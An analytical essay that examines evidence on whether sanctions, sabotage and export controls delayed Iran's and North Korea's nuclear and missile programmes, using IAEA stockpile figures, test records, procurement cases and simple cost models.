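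Iran had barely begun enriching uranium in 2006. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) describes two pilot cascades that ran mostly empty. Seven years later Iran had two large plants, at Natanz and Fordow, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2013) gives the number of centrifuges there. The figures for the period under the nuclear deal come from IAEA (2017) and from the text of the same report published by Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2017). For the period after the US withdrawal, the centrifuge figures come from IAEA (2020) and the uranium figures from Janes, a defence publisher. The last row is from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

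Reports before the deal gave the mass of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, while later reports give only the mass of the uranium in it. By the conversion in the IRNA text, 300 kg of the gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium, so the table lists the 7,154 kg of low-enriched gas reported in 2013 as about 4,840 kg of uranium.

Iran installed centrifuges fastest while sanctions were at their heaviest. The main plant at Natanz had roughly 8,000 first-generation machines in late 2011 and 15,416 in August 2013. Installation then almost stopped, with only four more added by November, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*. *Iran Putting Brakes on Nuclear Expansion Under Rouhani* (Dahl, 2013) linked the pause to Iran's new president, Hassan Rouhani. Sanctions had not suddenly tightened that autumn.

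The number of machines also overstates how much Iran could enrich. In November 2013 Iran was feeding uranium into only 52 of the 90 complete first-generation cascades at Natanz, and into none of its 1,008 more advanced centrifuges there. Poorly made machines, missing parts or a wish to avoid provoking an attack could each explain the idle cascades.

The largest fall in the record came with the deal, when Iran's stock shrank from nearly five tonnes to a tenth of a tonne. In May 2021 it was still about a third smaller than in 2013. After the United States left the deal in May 2018, Iran kept to the limits for another year under renewed US sanctions. It then dropped them step by step and stopped observing them altogether in February 2021. The programme therefore stood still and later tripled its stock under much the same sanctions.

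Separative work shows how much enrichment a uranium stock has undergone better than total weight does. If a plant's waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 60 per cent takes about 125 units of separative work, and a kilogram at 5 per cent takes about 7. The 441 kg at 60 per cent that Iran held in June 2025 therefore took more work than its 6,024 kg at up to 5 per cent. Assuming every batch was enriched to the top of its reported range, Iran's uranium gas represented about 40,000 units in November 2013, 500 in February 2017, 18,000 in May 2021 and 110,000 in June 2025. By this measure, the stock was nearly three times as large when Israel attacked in June 2025 as in November 2013.

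### The jump in 60 per cent material

Iran's stock at 60 per cent grew from 182.3 kg on 26 October 2024, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), to an estimated 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. That is 258.6 kg in 230 days. With an average month of 30.4 days, the rate is

258.6 ÷ (230 ÷ 30.4) ≈ 34.2 kg a month.

In the previous quarter the stock had grown by 17.6 kg in 70 days, or about 7.6 kg a month. The pace had since risen to four and a half times that. The IAEA estimates that the June 2025 stock would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, so at the new rate Iran was adding enough for another weapon every five or six weeks.

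Two cascades at Fordow went from producing less than 5 kg a month of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to more than 34 kg, with hardly any new equipment. According to the IAEA's May 2025 report, the increase followed a change on 5 December 2024, when Iran began feeding the cascades uranium enriched to 20 per cent instead of 5 per cent. They held 335 centrifuges before the change and up to 350 in May.

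The new method used up uranium that Iran had already enriched to 20 per cent. That stock fell from 839 kg to 184 kg between October and June, and at the pace of the last four weeks it would have run out in less than two months. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA that it planned to start making 20 per cent material in another part of Fordow.

| Period | Growth of 60% stock | Growth of separative work in all the uranium gas |
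|---|---|---|
| 17 August–26 October 2024 | 7.6 kg a month | about 2,600 units a month |
| 26 October 2024–13 June 2025 | 34.2 kg a month | about 4,300 units a month |

Measured in separative work, enrichment sped up by only about 60 per cent. Part of that increase came from running more centrifuges. At Natanz, for instance, Iran was running 31 cascades of one advanced type in May 2025, up from 15 in late October.

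Iran evidently had the money and parts to produce more than the 7.6 kg of 60 per cent enriched uranium it was making each month in October 2024, since it could multiply output by changing what it fed into centrifuges it already owned. It made that change for political reasons. On 16 November inspectors confirmed that Iran was preparing to stop adding to its 60 per cent stock. The IAEA's board censured Iran five days later, and Iran began the new feeding arrangement two weeks after that. US secondary sanctions and FATF countermeasures were in force throughout.

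Sanctions could still have mattered earlier, for example by leaving Iran with fewer centrifuges in 2024 than it would otherwise have had. But the episode shows how easy it is to draw the wrong conclusion from a quarterly figure. At 7.6 kg a month, Iran would have reached 440.9 kg in August 2027. An analyst who used that quarter as the rate without sanctions, r₀ in the earlier delay formula, would conclude that something had brought the programme forward by more than two years.

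### After the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the strikes had extensively damaged the underground halls at Natanz and probably done very significant damage at Fordow. The strikes also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts, and no other event in the record destroyed so much equipment so quickly.

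Estimates of the resulting delay still differed widely. An early report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, and the Pentagon said a week later that it was probably closer to two years. The length of the delay depends on how much equipment and uranium survived, which nobody outside Iran has been able to check. Analysts can't agree on the delay from a bombing campaign with known targets and dates, so a precise figure for the delay from bank restrictions deserves even more suspicion.

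Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency could not verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. Together these make 9,040.5 kg, the same as the agency's estimate of Iran's uranium gas on the day the 2025 attacks began. The figures therefore reflect the stock on that day and don't show whether it has changed since.

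Much of Iran's highly enriched uranium may have survived. Iran had kept uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in tunnels at Isfahan that appear to be intact, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*. On the eve of the present war, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that satellites had seen regular traffic at the entrance early in 2026. The IAEA is also worried about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it had planned to inspect on the day the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

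Iran let inspectors visit its Bushehr power station in September 2026 but none of its enrichment sites. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The agency had been losing knowledge of the programme for years. Since February 2021 Iran has not let it check how many centrifuges workshops produce, and in June 2022 Iran removed the monitoring equipment. Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it had in storage when it was bombed.

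Snapback, in September 2025, falls within this gap, so there is no measured rate of enrichment from either side of it to compare.

### North Korea's tests

Outsiders can date North Korea's underground nuclear tests exactly and estimate their yields roughly, because the explosions shake the ground far beyond the country's borders. The yields below are such estimates. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 km.

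| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test, under 1 kiloton |
| May 2009 | Second nuclear test, a few kilotons |
| December 2012 | First satellite in orbit |
| February 2013 | Third nuclear test, about 10 kilotons |
| January 2016 | Fourth nuclear test, about 10 kilotons |
| September 2016 | Fifth nuclear test, about 10–25 kilotons |
| July 2017 | First ICBM flight |
| September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test, probably well over 100 kilotons |
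| November 2017 | First flight of a larger ICBM |
| March 2022 | First full ICBM test since 2017 |
| April 2023 | First flight of a solid-fuel ICBM |
| October 2024 | Larger solid-fuel ICBM flies for 86 minutes |

Five of North Korea's six nuclear tests came after the first UN asset freezes, and four came after FATF called for countermeasures in 2011. Those measures did not stop North Korea from learning to build much bigger bombs. The tests are weaker evidence about the broad export bans of late 2017, because North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since most of them took effect.

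North Korea's nine years without a nuclear test are poor evidence that sanctions delayed its programme. In April 2018, shortly before his first meeting with Donald Trump, Kim Jong Un announced that the country no longer needed nuclear or long-range missile tests. He may have been short of money, satisfied with the 2017 result or eager for a deal. ICBM tests resumed in 2022, while the same bans were in force and before large-scale arms sales to Russia began, so the bans alone can't have caused the earlier pause in those tests.

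Solid-fuel missiles take less time to prepare for launch than liquid-fuel ones, so they are harder to find and destroy on the ground. Developing them takes years of work on large motors. North Korea flew its first solid-fuel ICBM less than six years after its first ICBM of any kind, and did most of that work under the harshest export bans and during the border closure.

### Warheads and enrichment plants

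Nobody outside North Korea has counted its warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads in January 2025, and enough fissile material for up to 40 more. Late that year Lee Sang-kyu, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, put the number at 127–150. His estimate is about three times SIPRI's number of assembled warheads, but at most 1.7 times SIPRI's upper total of 90, which includes the unused material.

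Most of these estimates begin with fissile material. If a country has H kilograms of highly enriched uranium and P of plutonium, and puts h or p kilograms in each weapon, it could build about

W = H/h + P/p

weapons. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that North Korea might have as much as 2,000 kg of highly enriched uranium. At 25 kg a weapon that is enough for 80, and at 15 kg it is enough for 133. A more efficient design could therefore account for a difference of more than 50 warheads without any disagreement about the uranium. The uranium figure itself is a guess about how many centrifuges North Korea runs and how well they work.

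These estimates can change even when the arsenal does not. SIPRI's estimate fell from 40–50 warheads for January 2021 to 20 for January 2022 because SIPRI switched from counting warheads that North Korea could have built to counting those it had probably assembled. A reader who compared the two figures with the sanctions timeline could wrongly conclude that the arsenal had shrunk.

Satellite images give firmer evidence that production is growing. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's board on 18 November 2026 that North Korea had begun another extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon in mid-September. The exterior was finished by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The agency had recently identified another enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea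 external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026), and outsiders believe there are others at Kangson and Kusong.

Plutonium production also seems to be continuing. In the same statement, Grossi said that the small reactor at Yongbyon was probably still running and that a newer light-water reactor had operated since April, according to UA.News' *North Korea is expanding its uranium enrichment plant* (2026).

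The construction is good evidence that financial measures are not stopping enrichment in 2026, because a country whose enrichment programme had run out of money would be unlikely to keep building halls for it. It is weaker evidence about the years before 2023, because North Korea now has income from Russia and much more from theft. A finished roof also doesn't show how many centrifuges are under it or when they will start.

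### Sabotage, killings and technical trouble

The effects of sabotage, unlike those of financial measures, can appear in the record within weeks. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021), an American research group, inferred from IAEA data that the explosion had damaged about half of the cascades then enriching uranium, and that output had fallen by more than half.

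Six days after the explosion, inspectors confirmed that Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time (IAEA, 2021). Iran's leaders had announced the step as a response to the attack. They might have taken it later anyway, but the timing suggests that the sabotage reduced the quantity of enriched uranium and hastened enrichment to a higher level.

The evidence on Stuxnet, the most famous case, is less clear. This computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds. Iran replaced about a thousand machines around the end of 2009. In early November that year, 12 of the 18 cascades in one unit at Natanz were under vacuum with no uranium in them (IAEA, 2009). That is consistent with sabotage, but Iran also had 38 of 90 cascades idle four years later, long after the worm had become public.

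In 2012, The New York Times reported internal Obama administration estimates that the whole sabotage campaign had set Iran's programme back by eighteen months to two years. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence for a lasting effect inconclusive, since enrichment capacity grew while the worm was supposedly at work. A temporary loss of a thousand machines is credible, but a two-year delay is a much stronger claim because it depends on what Iran would otherwise have done with them.

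The main financial measures of 2011–12 had no visible effect comparable to that of the 2021 power cut. Iran's output of low-enriched uranium stayed roughly level in 2012 and 2013, while the country installed thousands of new centrifuges. However, a payment problem would probably act more slowly than an explosion, and might show up only as a smaller expansion than planned.

The effects of killing Iranian scientists are even harder to trace. Assassins killed at least four people connected with the programme between 2010 and 2012, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of its weapons work, in November 2020. Centrifuge counts show no clear change at these dates, but they would not show a loss of expertise in weapon design, because inspectors measure uranium and have little access to design work. Like the power cut, the attack on Fakhrizadeh was meant to slow the programme but gave its supporters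 an argument for going further. Within days of his death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent, which began in January 2021.

The heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, is probably the best candidate for a delay caused by ordinary technical trouble or missing equipment. In 2013 Iran told the IAEA that it could not start the reactor early in 2014 as planned, and inspectors noted that it still lacked cooling pumps and a refuelling machine. The 2015 deal then required a redesign. Iran later expected to commission the new version in 2023, but by 2024 it had postponed this to 2025. Trouble paying for imported components could explain these delays, but so could poor engineering or low priority.

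### Iran's own restraint

Iran's biggest known retreat from weapons work came before the UN's financial measures. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003. The Security Council first froze assets at the end of 2006, so the freeze can't have caused the halt, although older US sanctions were already in force. The exposure of Iran's secret sites in 2002 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 are more plausible causes.

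A country may also keep its stock small by choice. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2013), an American research organisation, calculated that Iran had 133.1 kg of 20 per cent uranium in November 2013. It considered 155 kg the minimum needed for one weapon after further enrichment, and also Israel's probable threshold for an attack. Over the previous year Iran had removed about 115 kg from this stock, mostly by converting it into a form suitable for reactor fuel. Without these removals, it would have had about 248 kg. Iran could make enough to exceed the threshold but stayed below it, so the small stock is evidence of caution and almost no evidence of a shortage of money.

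In these cases Iran held back from something it was able to do. Financial pressure may have contributed to that caution, but negotiating records are better evidence of its influence than uranium stockpile figures.

### Plans, forecasts and other countries

Comparing a programme with its own plans is one way to look for delay. In November 2006 Iran said that it would install 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz by March 2007 and eventually 60,000, according to the Arms Control Association (2006). It had about 3,000 in place by November 2007, roughly eight months late. The UN asset freezes were less than a year old by then, and Iran had probably bought much of the equipment before they began, so optimistic planning is a likelier explanation for the delay than the freezes.

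Iran never came near President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's target of 60,000 centrifuges. In June 2025 it had about a third of that number, although many of its newer machines could enrich several times as much as the old ones. The shortfall is weak evidence that anything slowed the programme, because Ahmadinejad liked to boast and the target had no date.

Foreign forecasts are no better as a baseline. Israeli politicians warned in the early 1990s that Iran could have a bomb within about five years, so the programme was already behind their forecast before the first UN sanctions. American intelligence agencies were more cautious, judging in 2007 that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. Iran arguably had that ability by 2013, within that range and during the heaviest sanctions. But the forecasters knew that some sanctions were coming,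 so their estimate isn't a forecast of the programme without sanctions.

Jacques Hymans compared nuclear weapons projects across countries in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). Successful projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about seventeen. He attributes much of the difference to management, because many of the later projects belonged to governments that interfered with their scientists, promoted people for loyalty and demanded quick results. A slow Iranian programme would fit this pattern even without financial measures. But export controls also became much stricter after 1970, so management is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

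The same kind of comparison gives contradictory results for North Korea. North Korea took almost eleven years to get from its first nuclear test to what was probably a thermonuclear one, in which a fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion reaction. The fastest of the five older nuclear powers took less than three years and the slowest about eight and a half, so North Korea looks slow by this measure.

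The missile test record suggests the opposite. The United States took less than four years to move from its first ICBM flight to a solid-fuel ICBM, the Soviet Union about nine and China nearly twenty-eight. North Korea took less than six years. It could learn from the others' designs and may have had foreign help, but it had far less money.

These gaps between countries are much larger than the effect an analyst would be looking for. The economic losses discussed earlier were compatible with a delay of a couple of years over a decade. An analyst might not be able to distinguish a delay of that size from the difference between two successful missile programmes, or between two honest estimates of what North Korea would have done with open access to banks.

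## Evidence from investigations of procurement and payments

Seizures, court cases, sanctions notices and interviews with former buyers can show what Iran tried and failed to buy, at least for particular orders, while inspectors' counts of its centrifuges can't. The procurement evidence suggests that shortages of a few materials held back Iran's better centrifuges around 2010, though controls on goods probably contributed more than controls on money. On North Korea, two researchers who interviewed former buyers concluded that sanctions had made the country better at procurement.

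### Steel, carbon fibre and vacuum equipment

A centrifuge's rotor, the tube that spins, has to be strong and light. A longer rotor can do more enrichment, so many designs join two or more tubes with bellows, flexible joints that let the rotor bend slightly as it speeds up. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* calls carbon fibre ideal for both the tubes and the bellows, and lists aluminium and special steels as alternatives. One of these steels is maraging steel, an unusually strong alloy under strict export controls.

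Iran depended on imports of maraging steel, carbon fibre, vacuum pumps and vacuum gauges for its centrifuges, according to a 2012 article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that favoured combining sanctions with diplomacy. The article quotes the UN panel of experts that investigated breaches of the sanctions on Iran from 2010 to 2016. In May 2011 the panel reported that sanctions were "constraining Iran's procurement" for its nuclear and missile programmes and so slowing both. The article also quotes the Institute for Science and International Security, which claimed that sanctions "are forcing Iran to make less than desirable design choices".

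The history of Iran's second-generation centrifuges gives this claim some support. These centrifuges derive from a Pakistani design with a maraging steel rotor. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* describes Iran's first versions, the IR-2 and IR-3, as shorter machines with a single carbon-fibre rotor. These ran more slowly, which made them less likely to break but also less effective. The later IR-2m had two carbon-fibre tubes joined by a maraging steel bellows.

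In the institute's report *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*, Burkhard and Albright note that Iran had not made the IR-2m for years. Iran had told inspectors that a newer model, the IR-6, had carbon-fibre bellows, but in 2021 it showed interest in metal ones, most likely of maraging steel. If the carbon-fibre bellows had worked well, Iran would have had little reason to go back to metal, so it may have settled for a second-best design when it couldn't get the steel. But Iran might also have chosen carbon fibre because it hoped to make it at home. The 2015 deal also restricted its work on advanced centrifuges for part of this period.

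A worse design matters less if the country can build more machines. Suppose the preferred centrifuge does 4 units of separative work a year and the substitute does 3. A plant with 1,000 substitutes would take sixteen months to do what 1,000 of the better machines would do in twelve. A plant with about 1,333 substitutes would also take twelve months, so the shortage would raise the cost without causing a delay.

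The institute also claimed that Iran would have had nuclear weapons by 2012 without sanctions and other measures. This is much harder to accept, because it doesn't separate the effect of sanctions from that of sabotage and other measures. It also assumes that Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, which their restraint in 2003 and 2013 makes doubtful.

### What Iran still obtained

Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, also has maraging steel bellows, according to Iran Watch. Iran nearly doubled the number of IR-1s at Natanz between late 2011 and August 2013, so it evidently had enough of the steel for thousands of them, whether from old stocks, new imports or its own production. The Center for American Progress had doubted in 2012 that Iran could get the materials for the centrifuges it wanted at Natanz and Fordow. A decade later, shortages no longer prevented Iran from deploying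 better machines in large numbers either. An October 2022 report listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran* is about the country's "vastly increased" deployment of advanced centrifuges at Natanz.

Iran also continued to get pressure transducers, vacuum gauges that measure gas pressure in centrifuge cascades. Between 2009 and 2012 a Chinese trader, Sihai Cheng, supplied an Iranian company with more than a thousand American-made ones. A US court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2016. His conviction may have discouraged other traders, but the gauges had already reached Iran. *Illicit Trade Networks*, a book of case studies by the Institute for Science and International Security, has a chapter on these instruments and another on Iran's purchases of carbon fibre.

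The record on missiles is similar. StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2009), an article on a popular military website, reports that American and European investigators had stopped Iranian attempts to buy nearly a hundred tons of metals that Iran could not make, including maraging steel and tungsten powder. It also says that Iran was building dozens of long-range missiles a year with smuggled parts and materials. Heeley and Sahay (2013), in *Are Sanctions on Iran Working?*, write that sanctions had made it difficult to import aluminium powder for missiles. They say that sanctions may have contributed to a slowdown in enrichment but were probably not the only cause.

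Recent US sanctions notices show that Iran still needs foreign materials and still finds suppliers. One notice, reported by *This is Beirut*, targeted networks in Germany, Turkey, Oman and Iran that had obtained carbon fibre and resins. In May 2025 the United States listed six people and twelve organisations for supplying carbon-fibre materials to the Revolutionary Guards (Omar, 2025, *US sanctions target Iran-China network behind missile program*). That network aimed to help Iran make missile materials at home. A country that succeeds in this must still import the ingredients, but these usually have more sellers and more innocent uses than finished parts.

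Another notice in 2025 listed five firms and one person, all based in Iran, for supporting Iran's nuclear agency and its centrifuge maker, according to Space War. The firms may have no foreign assets, so an asset freeze may do little to them.

The United States has sanctioned the Iranian propellant maker Parchin Chemical Industries for 17 years, and the UN has frozen its assets. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Iran's Rocket Fuel Supply Chain*, the US Treasury says a three-person business still arranged foreign purchases of propellant chemicals for the company over the previous two years. The freeze probably forced Parchin to use intermediaries and raised its costs, but it did not cut off the supply.

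Dan Harper, writing for the Stimson Center in 2011, found the effect on the nuclear programme "harder to see" than the effect on the economy. Several reports suggested that sanctions had slowed Iran's purchases for second-generation centrifuges, while others said that Iran got around UN sanctions for most of what it needed. These reports are compatible, because a programme can get most of its parts on time and still be held up waiting for the rest.

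### Controls on goods and controls on money

Most of the Iranian evidence concerns export controls, which stop a seller from shipping a part, rather than financial measures, which stop the buyer from paying for it. Governments restrict exports of maraging steel, high-grade carbon fibre and vacuum gauges whether or not the payment goes through, and none of the accounts above attributes a failed order to a refused payment. These accounts are therefore better evidence that export controls work than that financial measures do.

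Harper's evidence on banks concerns much larger sums. Between 2006 and 2010, the US Treasury persuaded 80 foreign banks to refuse transactions involving Iranian banks. India, South Korea and China reportedly owed Iran billions for oil because they couldn't find a way to pay. This reduced the money Iran could use, but a buyer who needs a few hundred thousand dollars for a part has many more ways to pay than a refinery buying oil.

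Controls on payments can still add to a delay. Suppose a buyer needs one part, and each attempt to get it takes three months whether or not it succeeds. Export controls stop a share g of attempts, and payment controls stop a share b of the rest. On average the buyer waits

T = 3 / ((1 − g)(1 − b))

months. If g is 40 per cent and b is 20 per cent, the average wait is 6.25 months. Without payment controls it would be 5 months, so they add 1.25. If there were no export controls, the same payment controls would lengthen the wait only from 3 months to 3.75. Financial measures thus do more when export controls already make each purchase uncertain. A buyer who orders early enough can still avoid the delay.

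Financial measures can also help investigators. A bank's records may link an ordinary-looking trading company to a weapons programme, and customs officers can then watch that company's shipments. Any resulting seizure appears to come from export controls alone, so case reports may understate the value of financial measures.

### Higher fees and better middlemen

John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of MIT studied the North Korean side of the trade. Over three years they interviewed defectors who had worked for state trading companies, which the regime runs to buy both lawful and forbidden goods. The summary of their Belfer Center paper, *Stopping North Korea, Inc*, says that sanctions meant to deny North Korea weapons materials had not worked, and that in some ways they had, on net, improved its procurement.

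Park and Walsh explained how sanctions had improved North Korea's procurement at a public event in Washington, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016). When sanctions made business with North Korea riskier, Chinese middlemen kept doing it but asked for higher commissions. These attracted more capable firms, which could arrange transport and financing through their own partners. North Korean buyers also moved to China with their families, learned how the market worked and chose better partners. Park said that sanctions had caused some of the buyers real difficulty at first, but the pressure forced them to replace their inefficient methods with better ones.

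It is not obvious why stricter enforcement should favour the better firms, since they face more risk too. A small model helps. A middleman accepts an order if the fee is at least

f = c + pL,

where c is what he could earn from other work in the same time, p is the chance that the authorities catch him, and L is what he loses if they do. Suppose North Korea hires whoever asks for the lower fee.

| Enforcement | Small trader's fee | Capable firm's fee | Who gets the order | Chance of being caught |
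|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $5,000 + 10% × $50,000 = $10,000 | $20,000 + 2% × $100,000 = $22,000 | Small trader | 10% |
| Stricter checks | $5,000 + 50% × $50,000 = $30,000 | $20,000 + 5% × $100,000 = $25,000 | Capable firm | 5% |
| Stricter checks and a threat to the firm's bank access | $30,000 | $20,000 + 5% × $2 million = $120,000 | Small trader | 50% |

In the second row, the sanctions have more than doubled the price, so by that measure they work. But they have also halved the chance that the authorities stop the order, because North Korea now hires a firm that it previously had no reason to pay for. In the third row, the capable firm risks losing its access to dollars, and with it most of its ordinary business, so it asks for too much and North Korea has to go back to the small trader.

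So the argument depends on whether capable middlemen have much to lose, and Park and Walsh found evidence that some do. Large Chinese financial firms that wanted to do business in New York or Geneva hired compliance staff and tried to avoid North Korean customers. The firms that profited from the higher fees presumably had less business abroad to protect. On this reading, sanctions that threaten a firm's whole business should work better than those that only make each order riskier.

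Some of the improvement may also have had nothing to do with sanctions. China's economy was booming, more foreign manufacturers had set up there, and its trade with North Korea rose steeply after the Chinese premier visited Pyongyang in 2009. Park himself reports that high coal prices left North Korea with a lot of money in China. With more money and a growing market next door, North Korea would probably have found better suppliers even without sanctions.

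Jonathan Pollack of Brookings raised other doubts at the same event. The interviews were few and dated from 2014, and the trade figures in one chart stopped in 2011. Walsh accepted that the study was a snapshot. Pollack also asked whether there was a limit to the commissions North Korea could pay. If the limit in the example were $20,000, neither middleman would take the order under stricter checks, and the sanctions would work simply by raising the price.

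One Free Korea's *John S. Park of the Harvard Kennedy School thinks North Korea has* (2014), an earlier post on a blog that supports sanctions, argued that Park was too pessimistic, because al-Qaeda, Iran and the Medellín cartel had all employed clever money launderers and the US Treasury had beaten them. These are poor precedents. Colombian police killed the cartel's leader, and cocaine continued to reach the United States. Iran was expanding enrichment during its worst years of financial pressure. The blog is fair in its narrower point that the record of badly funded enforcement is weak evidence of what well-funded enforcement could do.

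Park and Walsh judged that some parts of the weapons programmes would continue to depend on imports and that denying those imports was still worthwhile. They recommended acting against the buyers directly, for example by expelling North Korean diplomats who work for trading companies, because a replacement needs time to learn the market. *North Korea’s Black Knights and Dark Networks*, a RAND study by Mallory, Geneson and colleagues, also recommends expelling such people and closing the companies' foreign branches. An experienced buyer has knowledge that North Korea can't replace just by paying a higher commission.

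### The tighter sanctions of 2016–17

The National Committee on North Korea's *Sanctions Special Report* describes how a near-total trade ban replaced measures aimed at weapons work and illicit income in 2016–17. Park and Walsh did their interviews before this change. The ban covered the coal trade, which had helped to pay for the commissions, and secondary sanctions gave Chinese firms more to lose. If the model above is right, both changes should have made procurement harder.

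Some evidence suggests that prices rose and money became short. Hinrich Foundation's *The complicated truth about sanctions on North Korea* reports that North Korea pays a "massive risk premium" over market prices for smuggled oil. The Asan Forum's *Sanctions and Nuclear Weapons are Changing North Korea* shows that imports of machinery and transport equipment fell as the bans took hold, while imports of consumer goods held up fairly well. The UN ban on most machinery sales to North Korea can't explain the fall, because the figures end in October 2017, two months before that ban. One possible reason is that the state firms that buy machinery were short of money.

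None of this visibly stopped the weapons work. North Korea developed its solid-fuel ICBMs mostly under these bans, so either it got the foreign parts it needed or it learned to do without them. A paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) suggests a mixture of the two. It concludes that the programmes still rely on foreign technology, but their needs are shifting to highly specialised items from a few niche suppliers.

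That shift weakens the risk-premium argument. A higher fee can attract more middlemen, but it can't quickly create another manufacturer of a part that only three companies make. Governments can work closely with three companies, so controls on such parts may become more effective as North Korea needs to buy fewer kinds of parts.

*How North Korea Evades Sanctions* (Advisor Perspectives, 2017) reports that Park remained pessimistic, comparing North Korea to a "superbug" that has become resistant to sanctions, as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. The missile tests fit that view, but they don't show whether better middlemen were the reason for the resistance. New interviews with people who did the buying after 2017 would be a much better test.

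### What investigators see and miss

Most procurement cases become public because something went wrong for the buyer. Suppose a programme places 100 orders, and the authorities block 10, discover another 5 after delivery and never learn of the other 85. Two thirds of the 15 known cases are failures, although the true failure rate is 10 per cent. Someone relying on court records would therefore think procurement fails much more often than it does.

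Trends in the number of cases can be just as misleading. The Center for American Progress reported that US officials were investigating 30 per cent more Iranian smuggling cases in 2012 than three years earlier, and treated this as a sign of tougher enforcement. It could also mean that Iran was buying more. Cases can even rise while trade shrinks. If orders fell from 100 to 60 but the share that authorities detected rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the number of known cases would rise from 10 to 12.

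Interviews with defectors can reveal purchases that no investigator noticed, but they have their own bias. People who leave may have failed at their jobs or fallen out with their superiors, and they may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Park and Walsh tried to guard against this by asking technical questions about contracts, costs and revenue, which someone who had never run a business would struggle to answer. Such questions are a good way to check that someone had done the job, but they can't show whether that person's experience was typical.

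US sanctions notices are accusations by a government that wants to pressure the target, and the evidence behind them is often secret. UN panels were more independent, but they relied heavily on what member states chose to tell them. A state might report a seizure in its own port but withhold information about a politically connected company. The UN panel's 2011 statement that sanctions were slowing Iran's programmes deserves some weight because the panel saw reports that outsiders did not, but those reports mostly concerned blocked orders.

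### After the UN panel on North Korea

The evidence on North Korea became narrower in 2024. The Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) reports that Russia began calling for a review of the sanctions in 2018 and, with China, for lifting some of them in 2019. After Russia started buying North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine, the UN panel of experts was investigating Russia's own breaches. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remained legally binding, but the UN no longer had an expert body to report on whether states obeyed them.

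The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. The team can publish findings that the UN panel could not. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* explains that Russia and China had used their positions on the panel and the Security Council's sanctions committee to remove violations by their own companies from public reports, which they cannot do with the new team's reports.

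The team also lost a check on its findings when it left out Russia and China. Russian and Chinese experts were often obstructive, but findings that survived their objections were more convincing. All eleven members of the new team oppose North Korea's weapons programmes, so none has a strong motive to look for innocent explanations. They may also treat Chinese companies leniently for fear of losing trade, which would bias the reports in the other direction.

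The team also lacks the panel's UN mandate, so neutral governments may ignore its questions. 38 North expects multinational companies to be more receptive because they fear losing access to Western banks. The team's members can impose their own sanctions based on its findings, but Russia and China can still block additions to the UN list. As the Lowy Institute points out, Russian authorities are unlikely to punish companies for trade that the Russian government itself ordered, however good the evidence.

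## Negotiations and cross-national studies of whether pressure changed decisions

Procurement records can show what a buyer paid and sometimes what he failed to get, but they don't explain why a government accepts or refuses limits on its programme. Researchers have studied those decisions by comparing many countries and reconstructing particular negotiations. The comparisons suggest that fear of sanctions has kept some governments from starting weapons programmes, though not governments like Iran's and North Korea's. In the negotiations, financial pressure gave both countries a reason to talk, but neither accepted limits until the United States had also changed its position.

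### Why sanctions fail against the countries that receive them

Once a country has started a weapons programme, sanctions rarely stop it. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller examined 22 such cases and found three successes, according to a discussion of the book by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (*Roundtable XI-9*, 2019). The failures include South Africa, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002. The success rate was 14 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3 and 35 per cent.

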